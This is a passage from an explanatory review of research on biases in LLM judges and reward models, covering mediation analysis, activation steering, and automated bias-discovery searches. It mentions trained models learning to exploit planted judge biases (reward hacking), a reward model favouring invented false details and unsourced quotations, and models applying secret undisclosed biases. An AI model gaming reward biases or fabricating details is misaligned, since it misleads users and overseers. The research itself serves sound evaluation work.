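Δsₘ(x, y) = sₘ(y | x) − median of sₚ(y | x) over the other models p

where sₘ is the log-probability that model m gives to the answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. A high value means that m finds the text more predictable than the other models do. Subtracting the median removes whatever makes a text predictable to all of them, such as common phrases.

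They correlated this measure with reward across 4,800 answers, using ten language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The average strength of the correlation was only about 0.1, but it was much higher for some pairs of reward model and language model. Resemblance to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had the highest positive correlation in all five reward models. The correlation was 0.24 for a reward model built on Qwen3-8B, but 0.25 and 0.27 for two built on Llama, so the Qwen result is weak evidence that a reward model favours its own family. The Qwen3-8B reward model's correlation with the style of Qwen3-8B itself was only 0.06.

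A shared preference, perhaps from similar training data, fits this pattern better than bias toward a model's own family. That preference might not be for style, because Fein and colleagues didn't edit the answers, and text that is unusually predictable to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct may simply be better.

Even a judge that takes no account of authorship can appear to favour itself. Suppose that, between equally good answers, a judge picks the one in markdown 80% of the time and chooses at random when both or neither use it. Its own answers use markdown 80% of the time and its rival's 30%. Only the judge's answer is then in markdown in 56% of comparisons, and only the rival's is in 6%. The judge gives itself 0.56 × 80% + 0.06 × 20% + 0.38 × 50% = 65% of the wins. A tester who had matched the answers for quality would read the 15 points above 50% as self-preference. Putting both answers in the same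 format would bring the figure down to 50%. A judge from another family with the same preference for markdown would also give the first model 65% of the wins, so a tester can check for this confounder without editing the answers.

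## What can mediation analysis show about the route a bias takes?

Mediation analysis splits a cause's effect on an outcome into the part that passes through a chosen intermediate variable, called a mediator, and the part that doesn't. If a judge favours its own answers only because they contain more markdown, formatting is the mediator, because authorship affects the formatting and the formatting affects the verdict. A mediator can be a property of the text or something inside the model.

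### Direct and indirect effects

Suppose that a judge scores its own answers higher than another model's, and that its own answers are also longer. Let a be 1 if the judge's model wrote the answer and 0 if the other model did. Write M(a) for the length the answer would have with author a, and S(a, m) for the score that an answer by author a would get at length m. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper that first appeared in 2001, defined three effects, which here become:

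total effect = E[S(1, M(1)) − S(0, M(0))]

natural direct effect = E[S(1, M(0)) − S(0, M(0))]

natural indirect effect = E[S(0, M(1)) − S(0, M(0))]

The direct effect is the effect of changing the author from the other model to the judge's model while keeping the answer at the length the other model would have given it. The indirect effect is the effect of changing the answer to the length the judge's model would have given it while keeping the other model as author.

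In this invented example, the other model writes 200 words and the judge's model writes 300:

| Author | Score at 200 words | Score at 300 words |
|---|---|---|
| Another model | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| The judge's model | 5.4 | 6.0 |

The total effect is 6.0 − 5.0 = 1.0 point. The direct effect is 5.4 − 5.0 = 0.4 and the indirect effect is 5.5 − 5.0 = 0.5. They add up to 0.9 rather than 1.0 because an extra 100 words raises the score of the judge's own answer by 0.6 points but the other model's by 0.5. Pearl showed that the two effects sum to the total in linear models, where no such interaction exists. In general, the total equals the direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse switch. Here, cutting the judge's own answer from 300 words to 200 lowers its score by 0.6, so the total is 0.4 − (−0.6) = 1.0.

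Pearl also describes a *controlled* direct effect, which fixes the mediator at a value the analyst chooses. In the example, this effect is 0.4 points at 200 words and 0.5 at 300. A tester who plans to make every model write 300 words needs the 0.5 figure.

A "direct" effect here means only one that doesn't pass through length. The 0.4 points could come from the judge recognising its own text, from better facts or from a more familiar tone, so a direct effect of authorship isn't necessarily self-preference.

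### Assumptions behind the split

Real answers supply only two of the four scores in the table, the 5.0 and the 6.0. A tester can get the other two by editing the answers or by estimating them with regression, which is possible because length also varies among answers by the same author.

Regression requires a strong assumption. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, call their version sequential ignorability, and it has two parts. First, once the analyst adjusts for variables that precede the cause, nothing else may affect both the cause and either the mediator or the outcome. Second, among cases with the same value of the cause, nothing unmeasured may affect both the mediator and the outcome. Randomising the cause guarantees the first part but, as *Semiparametric theory for causal mediation analysis* (2012)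 points out, it cannot guarantee the second.

Imai and colleagues illustrate the problem with an experiment on 136 students, who each watched a news report presenting a Ku Klux Klan rally as either a free speech issue or a threat to public order. The original researchers thought the public order version reduced tolerance for the rally by making students care more about order. They assigned the reports at random, but not how much students cared about order. Conservative students might both care more about order and be more sympathetic to the Klan, which would distort the estimated link between concern for order and tolerance for the rally.

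Thoroughness is an obvious candidate for such a confounder with evaluators. Suppose that being thorough adds 100 words to an answer and half a point to its score, and that length has no effect on the score. Longer answers will still score higher, so a regression that leaves out thoroughness will attribute its effect to length. Measuring thoroughness doesn't fully solve this, because the author also affects how thorough an answer is. Imai and colleagues note that when the cause affects a confounder, the data can't separate the direct and indirect effects without a further assumption.

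Editing an answer's length directly avoids the confounding only if the score depends on the length itself and not on how the answer reached that length. An answer padded from 200 words to 300 may score differently from one originally written at 300 words, so flawed rewrites are a problem here too.

### From patients to language models

In medicine, researchers cannot observe S(0, M(1)), the outcome for an untreated patient whose mediator has the value it would have had under treatment. But a researcher can run a language model on both versions of a text and copy internal values from one run into the other.

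Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, used mediation analysis to trace gender bias in GPT-2, an early language model. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. They measured the indirect effect through one neuron by keeping "nurse" in the text but setting the neuron to the value it takes when GPT-2 reads "man". They measured the direct effect by putting "man" in the text and holding the neuron at its "nurse" value.

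They did the same with attention heads, the components that move information between words. In the small version of GPT-2, changing 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect on one gender-bias test as changing all of them.

### A predictor that isn't a mediator

Length is the easiest text mediator to suspect because it correlates with so much else. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) tested whether length explains why a new version of a judge scores the same text differently. They had old and new versions of three open models score a fixed set of machine-learning research proposals. In one pair, Gemma 4 scored 0.80 standard deviations lower than Gemma 3 on the third of the proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest, and 0.43 higher on the third they had rated highest.

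A regression on features such as year, subfield, reviewers' ratings and length accounted for 46% of the variation in the Gemma gap. Gemma 4 judged longer proposals relatively favorably. Zhang and Yang describe style as a strong correlate too, but none of the predictors they list measures it.

They then took the 24 proposals with the most unusual gaps and had another model edit each in two ways. One edit cut the text to a median of 69% of its length while keeping every technical claim and number. The other removed hedging and rhetorical emphasis but kept the length almost the same. Both Gemma versions scored each original and each edit three times. Compression changed the size of the gap by +0.02 standard deviations (interval −0.15 to +0.21), and neutral wording changed it by +0.04 (−0.06 to +0.15).

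The gaps on the unedited proposals closely matched the earlier ones (r = 0.93), so the difference the experiment was meant to explain was stable. Length helped to predict which proposals the two versions would disagree about, but shortening the proposals didn't reduce the disagreement. We would expect this if, for example, Gemma 4 gave more credit for experimental detail. More detailed proposals tend to be longer, so length would predict the gap, but shortening a proposal without removing detail wouldn't change the gap.

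This was an exploratory test of one pair of judges, and it can't rule out effects smaller than about 0.2 standard deviations or effects from cutting the proposals much more. It also doesn't show that the Gemma models ignore length, because the gap between the two versions would stay the same if both deducted half a point from every shortened proposal.

Length couldn't have been a mediator here, because replacing the judge doesn't change the length of an existing proposal. The experiment tested moderation, meaning whether the two versions respond differently to length. A judge's knowledge can change with the version, so it can mediate the version's effect. Zhang and Yang tested this by giving both versions of Gemma and Qwen the same factual notes. The notes narrowed the gap by only 0.06 standard deviations (−0.04 to +0.16), and irrelevant notes narrowed it by more. But the factual notes covered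 only about 5% of the flaws that reviewers had found, so the versions could still differ in most of the relevant knowledge.

### Steering a judge towards a bias

Other researchers have looked for mediators inside the judge. At each layer, a language model represents what it has read as a long list of numbers, its activations. A *direction* is a fixed pattern of changes to that list. Researchers can steer the model by adding a multiple of the direction to the activations, or remove the direction by subtracting whatever part of the activations lies along it:

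steering: h′ = h + αv

removal: h′ = h − (h · u)u

Here h is the list of activations, v and u are directions of length one, and α sets the strength. If h is (3, 4) and u is (1, 0), removing the u direction from h leaves (0, 4).

*Inside the Unfair Judge* built its activation directions from seven biases named in earlier work. For the bandwagon bias, for example, the negative version of an answer came with a note that 87% of reviewers had found it unhelpful. The researchers kept the pairs in which the cue moved the score at least two points the expected way. They recorded the judge's activations on both versions and summarised the differences as a single direction, using methods such as a robust average. Adding this direction while the judge read clean answers lowered their scores, as the cue had done, and subtracting it while the judge read biased answers brought their scores back close to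 normal.

Any large enough disturbance might change a score, so they repeated the experiment with random directions of the same strength, which shifted scores at most a tenth as much. They also tried the direction for a different bias, which had less than half the effect of the correct direction but 2.8 to 4.5 times that of a random one.

The swap suggests that the directions have something in common, possibly that they partly encode a low score, whatever caused it. The researchers had selected pairs in which the cue changed the score, so the activations could differ because of the cue or because the judge was about to give a different score. The latter is more likely near the end of the network, where the model is preparing its output, and the bandwagon direction worked best at layer 31, one of the last. The researchers argue that the weaker effect of swapped directions rules out a single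 shared score direction, but the directions could still share a component.

### Removing length from a judge's activations

Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, removed a direction instead of adding one. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict length from a judge's activations, and used the probe's weights as the length direction. They then ran the judge again and subtracted the part of the activations along that direction before the remaining layers produced a verdict. Across their experiments on 41 open judges, length bias went from 0.41 to −0.11, a slight bias the other way.

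Agreement with human labels stayed the same, so the removal must have made about as many correct verdicts wrong as it made wrong verdicts correct. A preference for length sometimes leads to the right answer, and a judge without it still needs another way to recognise quality.

The length result also lacks a comparison with random directions. Mukherjee and Sitaram did run a similar control for position bias. Disabling the attention heads most responsible for it reduced the bias by 33% to 54%, while disabling random heads reduced it by about 3%. Without a control for length, it's hard to know how much of the change any disturbance to the activations would have caused.

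Mukherjee and Sitaram separate three claims about an internal signal: that a probe can read it, that changing it alters the verdict, and that the judge used it to reach the verdict. They provide evidence for the first two but not the third. Their results show that a successful probe isn't enough to establish the third, because the judges' activations contained information about the better answer that their verdicts didn't reflect. On a set of comparisons where the better-looking answer is the worse one, 50 judges agreed with human labels only 45.6% of the time. Probes trained on the same judges' activations agreed with the labels 84.6% of the time. This fell to 68.6% after the researchers removed the influence of length, position and other surface features.

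The same study found that direct logit attribution, a popular shortcut for locating biases, can point to the wrong components. It scores each component by what it adds directly to the final output, but 82% of the biased effect was indirect, passing through later components first. Attribution scores correlated only weakly (0.31) with the effects of disabling the components.

### When steering reverses good verdicts

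Self-preference is harder to isolate inside a model, because the model may be right to prefer its own answer. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B compare its own one-sentence news summaries with GPT-3.5's. Three other models voted on which summary was better. Llama's vote for its own summary counted as justified if most of the three agreed, and unjustified if most preferred GPT-3.5's.

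They built steering directions in two ways. The averaging method subtracted Llama's average activations on biased verdicts from those on unbiased ones. The optimisation method started with an arbitrary vector and adjusted it until adding it made Llama more likely to choose GPT-3.5's summary where it had wrongly chosen its own. The table shows how many verdicts each method reversed. An ideal method would score 100% in the second column and zero in the other two.

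| Method | Unjustified votes for itself | Justified votes for itself | Correct votes for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning about self-preference in the prompt | 0% | 100% | 88% |
| Fine-tuning on the three models' verdicts | 49% | 11% | 8% |
| Averaged direction, authors hidden | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Averaged direction, authors shown | 97% | 93% | 20% |
| Optimised direction, authors hidden | 97% | 47% | 50% |
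| Optimised direction, authors shown | 23% | 78% | 83% |

The averaged directions corrected 97% of Llama's unjustified votes for itself, but they also reversed almost all of its justified ones, while leaving most votes for GPT-3.5 unchanged. They seem to represent "choose the other model's summary" more than bias. Fine-tuning corrected only half as many unjustified votes but changed far fewer correct ones.

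Many of the votes that steering "corrected" may already have been right. When people checked the labels, they agreed with the three models on 80.2% of all cases but on only 43.8% of those labelled unjustified.

### Does the bias normally take this route?

A direction that can change a verdict may play little part in the judge's normal behaviour. *Inside the Unfair Judge* claims only that its directions are sufficient to change scores, and leaves the bias's usual route to other tests. Its steering also moved scores more than comparable edits to the text did, so the size of the steering effect doesn't measure the share of the bias that passes through the direction.

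A natural indirect effect would measure how much of the bias passes through the suspected direction in the judge's activations. Suppose that padding an answer raises its score from 6.0 to 6.8. The tester runs the judge on the original answer but sets its activations along that direction to the values they have on the padded copy. If the score is then 6.1, the direction carries 0.1 of the 0.8 points, even if pushing hard along it could raise the score by two. Running the padded answer with the original values is a useful second check, because the direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total effect.

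Setting activations by hand avoids unmeasured confounding between mediator and score, but confounding in the probe's training data can still leave the direction mislabeled. If a probe learns to predict length from ordinary answers, its "length" direction may partly represent thoroughness, because longer answers also tend to be more thorough. Removing that direction could then make a judge less sensitive to both. Training the probe on padded copies would help, since padding adds length without substance.

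These methods also require access to a model's internal states, which outsiders don't have for closed models. *Inside the Unfair Judge* measured biased scoring in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o mini, but it could examine activations only in open models. Its main activation results come from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024.

A more basic limit is that someone had to name each of these biases before anyone could build a direction for it. Sparse autoencoders, which learn directions without labels, are one way to try to avoid this. *Inside the Unfair Judge* used its directions to predict which answers a judge would mark down on three benchmarks that hadn't been used to build them, though the cues still came from the same seven biases. Given one answer that the judge marked down and one that it didn't, the predictor ranked them correctly 82% of the time, against 50% by chance.

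## Can a language model propose biases that no one has named?

In most of the tests so far, a person chose which attribute to test. A language model can make that choice instead. In the usual procedure, it reads answers along with the scores an evaluator gave them and proposes an attribute that might explain the differences in score. A second model edits the attribute into other answers, and the evaluator grades the original and edited versions. The first model then writes variations on the most promising attributes, and the cycle repeats.

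### High reward, low approval

Wang and colleagues presented their version of this search at ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2026. They looked for biases in Skywork-V2-8B, an open reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2 at the time. An attribute that raises the model's scores might also make answers better, so they showed the same edited pairs to an LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, as a substitute for human opinion. For each attribute A, they measured R(A), its average treatment effect on Skywork's reward, and J(A), the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the version with A (a tie counts as half). They called A a bias if R(A) was above 0 and J(A) was below 0.5. Suppose adding a slogan to 100 answers raises the average reward from 3.0 to 4.2, and the judge prefers the version with the slogan in 10 pairs and the version without it in the other 90. Then R is 1.2 and J is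 0.1, so the slogan counts as a bias.

Wang and colleagues ran a separate search on each of 20 topics, such as Python debugging and the meaning of dreams. Six open models answered the prompts, and Skywork scored the answers. The researchers then showed the proposer several answers to the same prompt with the scores reversed, so that the answers Skywork had scored highest had the lowest numbers. They asked it which features were more common in the low-scoring answers, which encouraged it to look for flaws. They didn't mention reward models or bias, because the proposer might then have listed biases described in its training data.

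Each search tested about 320 attributes over five rounds, starting with 64. After each round, it kept the attributes that best combined high reward with low approval, and a language model wrote four variations of each for the next round.

### How many finds are luck?

If none of those 320 attributes had any effect, about 16 would still pass a significance test at the 5% level. The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. With ten tests, a p-value of 0.004 becomes 0.04.

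Wang and colleagues applied the correction only to the roughly ten attributes per topic that reached validation, not to all 320. This is legitimate because validation used new prompts, so an attribute that reached it by chance would have to pass by chance again.

New prompts don't protect against a flawed rewriter, which can make the same unintended change to every answer. Only GPT-5 mini edited the answers during the search, but Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast also edited them for the validation and a final test. In the final test, an attribute had to pass with at least two of the three rewriters. The procedure takes the middle of the three p-values, doubles it and multiplies it by 17, the number of candidates. The result must be below 0.01, so the middle p-value must be below about 0.0003.

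The 17 candidates came from seven of the 20 topics. Thirteen significantly raised Skywork's reward, 12 significantly lowered the judge's approval, and 10 did both. The table shows five of the 17, with results for GPT-5 mini, Haiku and Grok in that order.

| Attribute | Change in reward | Judge prefers the version with it | Significant for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triple spaces between words | 1.27, 1.20, 1.00 | 2%, 2%, 2% | Both |
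| Quotation from a named official, with no citation | 1.29, 1.24, 1.10 | 18%, 14%, 8% | Both |
| Mistakes that get wrongdoers caught | 1.87, 1.57, 0.12 | 23%, 57%, 21% | Both |
| "Hope this helps!" at the end | 0.96, 0.93, 0.88 | 50%, 50%, 50% | Reward only |
| Long paragraphs in ideas for TikTok videos | 6.37, 0.27, 0.99 | 33%, 18%, 27% | Judge only |

The last row shows why the extra rewriters were necessary. Long paragraphs raised the reward by more than six points when GPT-5 mini wrote them, but by less than one point when the other rewriters did. GPT-5 mini was probably adding something else that Skywork scores highly. Two other candidates that failed on reward show the same pattern, presumably because a search that relies on one rewriter also selects for the other changes that rewriter tends to make.

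The two-of-three rule applies to reward and approval separately, so a bias can pass even if only one rewriter's edits produce both the higher reward and the judge's disapproval. In the third row, the reward clearly rose with edits by GPT-5 mini and Haiku, but the judge disapproved with edits by GPT-5 mini and Grok, so only GPT-5 mini's edits produced both effects. The same is true of an attribute that encourages conspiracy theorists to gather evidence. The other eight finds show both effects with at least two rewriters.

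Wang and colleagues count an attribute as a bias only if it makes an answer worse. "Hope this helps!" did not qualify because the judge showed no preference between answers with and without it. But the phrase adds nothing to an answer and raises the reward by nearly a point, so it is a bias by the ordinary standard that irrelevant features shouldn't affect the score.

### From a typo to triple spaces

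The strangest find came from the searches on political opinions. One of the sampled answers happened to contain a typo, and the proposer suggested typographical errors as an attribute. The idea then changed from round to round:

| Attribute | Change in reward | Judge prefers the version with it |
|---|---|---|
| Minor spelling or typographical errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0% |
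| Extra spacing between words | 0.91 | 22% |
| Triple spaces between words | 0.41 | 3% |

Skywork gave lower rewards to answers with either of the first two attributes, so neither was a bias. The search kept both because it also favours attributes that the judge strongly disapproves of. Attributes later derived from these two did raise the reward. In the final test, triple spacing added about 1.2 points. When converted into a probability, this means Skywork would give the triple-spaced answer about a 77% chance of being the better one.

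The effect depends on the topic. When Wang and colleagues tried triple spaces on all 20 topics, the reward rose by 2.37 points for prompts about conspiracy theories but fell by 3.68 for workplace emails. The change was positive for 13 topics and negative for seven. The average was only 0.07, so a tester who pooled the topics would have concluded that spacing hardly matters.

The effect of lists on the reward also depends on the topic. In an earlier check of formatting, turning text into a list changed the average reward by 0.02 points on 512 varied prompts, but by 2.30 on 64 requests for how-to guides. The preference for lists in how-to guides may not be a bias, because numbered steps make instructions easier to follow. Wang and colleagues measured only the reward in that check, so how the judge would rate the lists is unknown.

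Triple spacing might never matter in practice. None of the sampled answers contained it, and a model in training can't learn to exploit a bias if it never produces the text that the bias rewards. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) planted known biases in a judge and trained other models on its verdicts. The models learned to exploit a wording bias and a bias towards self-praise on both datasets. They didn't exploit the planted bias in two other settings, and the researchers think this is because the rewarded behaviour was rare in those domains. Wang and colleagues accept that some of the biases they found may have no effect on training, but point out that it is hard to predict which.

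### Invented details and bare refusals

The search also produced a finding with clearer practical importance. When users asked about plausible events that hadn't happened, Skywork preferred answers with an unsourced quotation from an official. In one example, the original answer said that the model couldn't verify whether a patch had changed a video game. The edited version added that the game's developer had "stated" there were no changes.

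Wang and colleagues suspected that the search had found a narrow case of a broader bias, so they wrote a more general attribute by hand: specific false details about the event that are subtle enough to sound true. Adding such details raised the reward by 2.52 points (±0.51), about twice as much as the quotation did, but the judge preferred the version with them only 15.6% of the time.

Length may explain some of the other findings. Many of the original answers that Wang and colleagues print are short refusals. In one example about sneaking into a concert, the rewrite keeps the refusal "I can't fulfill that request" and adds a sentence about mistakes that get people caught. The rewriters had instructions to keep the length about the same, but adding a topic to a five-word answer makes it much longer. Skywork may simply give bare refusals low rewards, in which case adding a harmless sentence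 of the same length would raise the reward as much. The researchers also usually compared an original with a single rewrite, so they lacked the protection of a second rewrite.

### How much does the search miss?

Refining attributes over several rounds seems to work better than proposing them all at once. Wang and colleagues compared searches with five rounds, three rounds and one round (known as best-of-N search), each testing 320 attributes in total. They scored each search by adding up the rewards of the biases it found, counting a bias for less if it resembled a stronger one already on the list. For example, if a search finds biases worth 2.0 and 1.5 points whose descriptions have a similarity of 0.8, its score is 2.0 + 1.5 × (1 − 0.8) = 2.3. The five-round search scored highest and the one-round search lowest. Wang and colleagues treat this result as provisional because only six topics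 produced biases that passed validation and each search ran only once.

Planting biases lets a tester see what a search misses, because the tester knows what it should find. Wang and colleagues raised or lowered the scores of answers that opened with a word like "Sure", used section headings or contained lists, then checked whether the proposer mentioned the right attribute. It did so most often when the attribute was neither rare nor nearly universal among the answers. The proposer can't directly propose an attribute that never appears, which helps explain why triple spacing emerged only after several rounds of variations.

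The proposer also named the planted attribute when random noise almost hid the attribute's effect on the scores. Wang and colleagues infer from this that the proposer doesn't rely strictly on the differences between high-scoring and low-scoring answers. It may be listing features that language models commonly notice in text, in which case the result is little evidence that it can detect an unfamiliar bias. The test covered only the first step of the search, with ten trials in each condition and three attributes that researchers already knew well.

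*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) reports a fuller test with planted biases. Models decided on job, loan and university applications, and a pipeline searched for influences that they didn't mention in their reasoning. It detected 34 of 40 biases that Gemma 3 27B had been told to apply secretly. It missed the other six because a filter wrongly classified them as disclosed. Five runs of the search on another model all found a gender bias, but only four found a preference for proficient English, so repeating a search can turn up biases that one run misses.

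### BiasScope's library of biases

In *BIASSCOPE*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) searched for biases in LLM judges by examining the judges' mistakes. They started with a library of seven known biases, including those towards length, position and authority. A "teacher" model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, rewrote the worse answer in each pair to appeal to one of these biases. When the judge then chose the worse answer, it had to explain its choice and then defend that explanation. The teacher read the defence, named and defined the bias it identified as the cause, and merged near-duplicates. Lai and colleagues hoped that defending a mistake would reveal more of the judge's reasoning, but this extra step only raised the number of biases found from 25 to 27 for one judge and from 43 to 48 for another.

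The teacher tested each proposed bias by applying it to the wrong answers in JudgeBench, a set of 620 pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. Accepted biases joined the library for the next round, and the process ran for at most four rounds. It produced 14 to 48 accepted biases for each of seven small and medium-sized judges. The edits raised the average error rate by 6.9 percentage points, from about 42.5% to 49.4%.

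These numbers depend on a loose acceptance rule. A bias counts as valid if the judge makes more errors on the edited pairs than on the originals, however small the difference. The rule includes no significance test and no correction for the number of biases tried. If an edit had no effect and the judge's verdicts varied at random, the bias would pass about half the time.

In the detailed results for Qwen3-8B, for example, the error rate on the unedited pairs was 36.7% in the first round. Lai and colleagues accepted "moral licensing" because the error rate with it was 37.1%, a difference of two or three verdicts. The error rate on the unedited pairs was also 37.1% in the third and fourth rounds.

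Noise can't explain the larger effects. "Elaboration bias" raised the same judge's error rate to 46.8%, which is about 60 additional mistakes. But the 6.9-point average comes from the same pairs that Lai and colleagues used to decide which biases to accept, and it leaves out every proposal that lowered the error rate. It therefore probably overstates how much a typical accepted bias would raise the error rate on new pairs.

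The number of biases per judge is also hard to interpret. Lai and colleagues conclude that stronger judges have fewer biases, because they found 48 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 19 in Qwen2.5-14B. But the smaller judge got 48.6% of the unedited pairs wrong, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A judge that makes more mistakes gives the teacher more explanations to analyse, so the teacher probably proposes more biases, which then go through the same lenient test.

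### Did the edits only add a bias?

Lai and colleagues told the teacher to keep the final answer the same, then checked whether it did. Using another model, they found that 6.6% of the supposedly wrong answers matched the correct ones before editing and 8.5% did afterwards. This 1.9-point increase is too small to explain the average effect, but it could explain the weakest biases on the list.

A greater concern is that the edits may have made the wrong answers better written. The teacher was told that it could make changes to improve clarity and persuasiveness, and that the revised answer should have both. A judge might choose such an answer because it is more polished, whatever bias the teacher was trying to add. That choice is still an error on JudgeBench, where only correctness counts, but it would be attributed to the wrong bias. Lai and colleagues could have checked for this by having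 the teacher improve the same answers with no bias specified, much as Yang, Levy and colleagues compare targeted edits with paraphrases.

Length is another possible cause. On RewardBench, the edits made answers nearly a third longer and raised Llama 3.1 8B's error rate from 24.9% to 46.4%. When Lai and colleagues cut the edited answers back to roughly their original length, the error rate fell to 27.9%. For Mistral 7B, the rate went from 34.7% to 54.7% and back to 36.1%. About nine-tenths of the increase disappeared, but they conclude that length isn't the key factor because some of it remained. Cutting an answer short also removes its ending, which would make a judge less likely to choose it for reasons other than length, so the share of the increase due to length could be anywhere from modest to very large.

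### JudgeBench-Pro

Lai and colleagues used ten biases found in Qwen2.5-1.5B to build a harder benchmark. They made ten edited versions of each of JudgeBench's 620 answer pairs and kept the 1,341 that Qwen3-32B got wrong in both answer orders. Human annotators then removed 163 in which the two answers were equivalent, leaving 1,178.

Five stronger judges did much worse on the resulting benchmark than on JudgeBench, with error rates rising by an average of 25.9 percentage points. GPT-4o's error rate rose from 36.7% to 74.7%, and Kimi K2's from 27.4% to 56.0%. Doubao-Seed-1.6 did best, with a rise from 11.9% to 20.4%.

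That may reflect the difficulty of the pairs as well as the effect of the biases. Lai and colleagues kept pairs that Qwen3-32B misjudged after the edit, whether or not it had judged them correctly before, so pairs that are difficult for any judge would be overrepresented even if the edits did nothing. They say that annotators confirmed that bias had caused the mistakes, but the procedure they describe mainly compares the two answers. Testing the five judges on the unedited versions of the same 1,178 pairs would separate the difficulty of the pairs from the effect of the edits.

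### Stricter tests

*Biases in the Blind Spot* tests proposed biases much more strictly than BiasScope does. Arcuschin and colleagues used 30 applications to generate candidate attributes and between 766 and 2,500 to test each one. Before testing, they used another model to discard 42% of the attributes because the edits changed something else as well. For each remaining attribute, they compared how many decisions flipped in its favour with how many flipped against it, and applied a Bonferroni correction. The search still confirmed effects as small as 1.5 percentage points. It recovered gender and racial biases that earlier researchers had found by hand, and also found preferences for Spanish speakers and formal writing.

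In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model write each proposed pattern as a short program that returns true or false for any text, which avoids disputes about whether an answer has the attribute. They tested the patterns on one part of the data and again on another, and controlled the false discovery rate, the expected share of accepted patterns that are flukes. This is less strict than a Bonferroni correction, which limits the chance of even one fluke.

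A pattern in the data may have no effect on the model, so Ravuru and Srivastava edited the patterns out and checked whether predictions changed. They tested ten patterns from a dataset about whether one sentence contradicts another. The language model BERT relied on nine of them, and the related model RoBERTa relied on six. They also ran the search on preference data from RewardBench 2 but skipped the editing stage, so those results describe only the data, not the behaviour of any reward model.

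### RewardExplainer's two-way filter

*RewardExplainer*, from September 2026, trains a model to propose biases. This explainer reads a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring answer and suggests an attribute of the first that may explain its higher score. A rewriter then adds that attribute to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its reward, and removes it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower its reward. Training teaches the explainer to imitate suggestions that pass both tests and avoid those that fail.

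Testing in both directions makes it harder to mistake a rewriter's habits for a bias. If the rewriter polishes every text it edits, both rewards will tend to rise, and the suggestion will fail the second test. But even a tiny change in the right direction counts, so edits that moved the reward at random would pass both tests a quarter of the time. For the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, suggestions from GPT-4o without training passed 38% of the time, and those from the trained explainers passed 43% to 45% of the time.

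The researchers started with 50 pairs of answers. They kept a suggested bias only if it passed both tests on pairs where RM-Mistral-7B disagreed with a human preference. Another model combined the remaining suggestions into six biases, including padding, prestigious language and precise statements of uncertainty. One of the six is as subtle as writing "You should expect around 70% accuracy" instead of "You can expect".

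People are less likely than a second AI judge to share a reward model's biases, so in that respect their preferences are a better standard. But the people had compared whole answers. If someone preferred an answer because its facts were right, and the reward model preferred the other because it had headings, headings could pass the filter as a bias even though the person liked them. Wang and colleagues' judge compared edited pairs, so when it rejected an answer, the attribute itself was more likely to be the reason.

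### Which finds were new?

Triple spacing is the clearest case of an unnamed bias. Nobody had set out to test it, it isn't a variety of any familiar bias, and it passed the test on new prompts with all three rewriters. A preference for claims that the model "continuously learns" from its conversations may be another. The fake quotations are close to the fake citations that testers had already used on LLM judges, although the search showed that a leading reward model favors responses with fake quotations. Telling conspiracy theorists that they are being responsibly vigilant is a form of flattery, which researchers had long known to look for.

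BiasScope mostly renamed known biases. The 14 it accepted for Qwen3-8B include length bias, which was in the starting library. At least seven others describe a preference for answers with more detail or explanation, under names such as "information bias", "explanation bias" and "educational bias". The list for Qwen2.5-1.5B includes both "simplification bias" and "complexity bias". In another run, the teacher identified speciesism in a judge because the judge had expressed doubt that a pufferfish was fit for public office.

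RewardExplainer's biases are more specific, but its prompt already named shortcuts for the explainer to consider, such as length, prestigious language and confidence, and three of the six biases are versions of those. Restating the user's details and mentioning extra applications are narrower biases that a tester might not have thought to try, though both also make an answer longer.

### What the proposer can't say and the judge doesn't mind

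A search that requires a second evaluator's disapproval can't find a bias that both evaluators share. Soumik found that Claude Sonnet 4 strongly preferred markdown to plain prose with the same content. If its successor Sonnet 4.5, the judge in Wang and colleagues' study, has the same preference and Skywork does too, the search would count markdown as an improvement and discard it as a candidate bias. Using several judges from different companies would help only if their biases differ. The method actually finds disagreement between two models, and Wang and colleagues suggest using it for that purpose more generally.

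Their search also considers only attributes that raise the reward. Skywork deducts an average of 2.2 points for emojis, and Fein and colleagues found that other reward models give correct answers lower scores for expressing doubt. To catch an unfair penalty, the proposer would have to describe it as a preference for the opposite attribute, such as the absence of doubt.

The remaining limit is that the proposer must come up with a bias and describe it briefly, and a rewriter must be able to change that attribute without disturbing the rest of the answer. Wang and colleagues discouraged attributes that would require major changes, which makes the tests cleaner but excludes anything to do with an answer's overall structure or line of argument. Patterns written as code cover even less, because a program can detect triple spaces but not a subtly false detail. Some biases may have no good description.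 Fein and colleagues found that five reward models gave higher scores to text that was unusually predictable to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A proposer could read thousands of those answers without being able to describe what they have in common.

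## Can a bias be detected without being described?

A tester can detect a bias that nobody can describe by changing answers in a way that shouldn't affect their quality and seeing whether the scores move. Write an evaluator's score for an answer x as

r(x) = q(x) + g(x)

where q is the score the answer deserves and g is the effect of everything irrelevant. If x′ is an equally good paraphrase of x, subtracting one score from the other leaves g(x′) − g(x). A paraphrase changes word choice, sentence length, punctuation and how predictable the text is to a language model, so the difference can expose a bias towards any of these. It can't show which one was responsible, because they all changed together.

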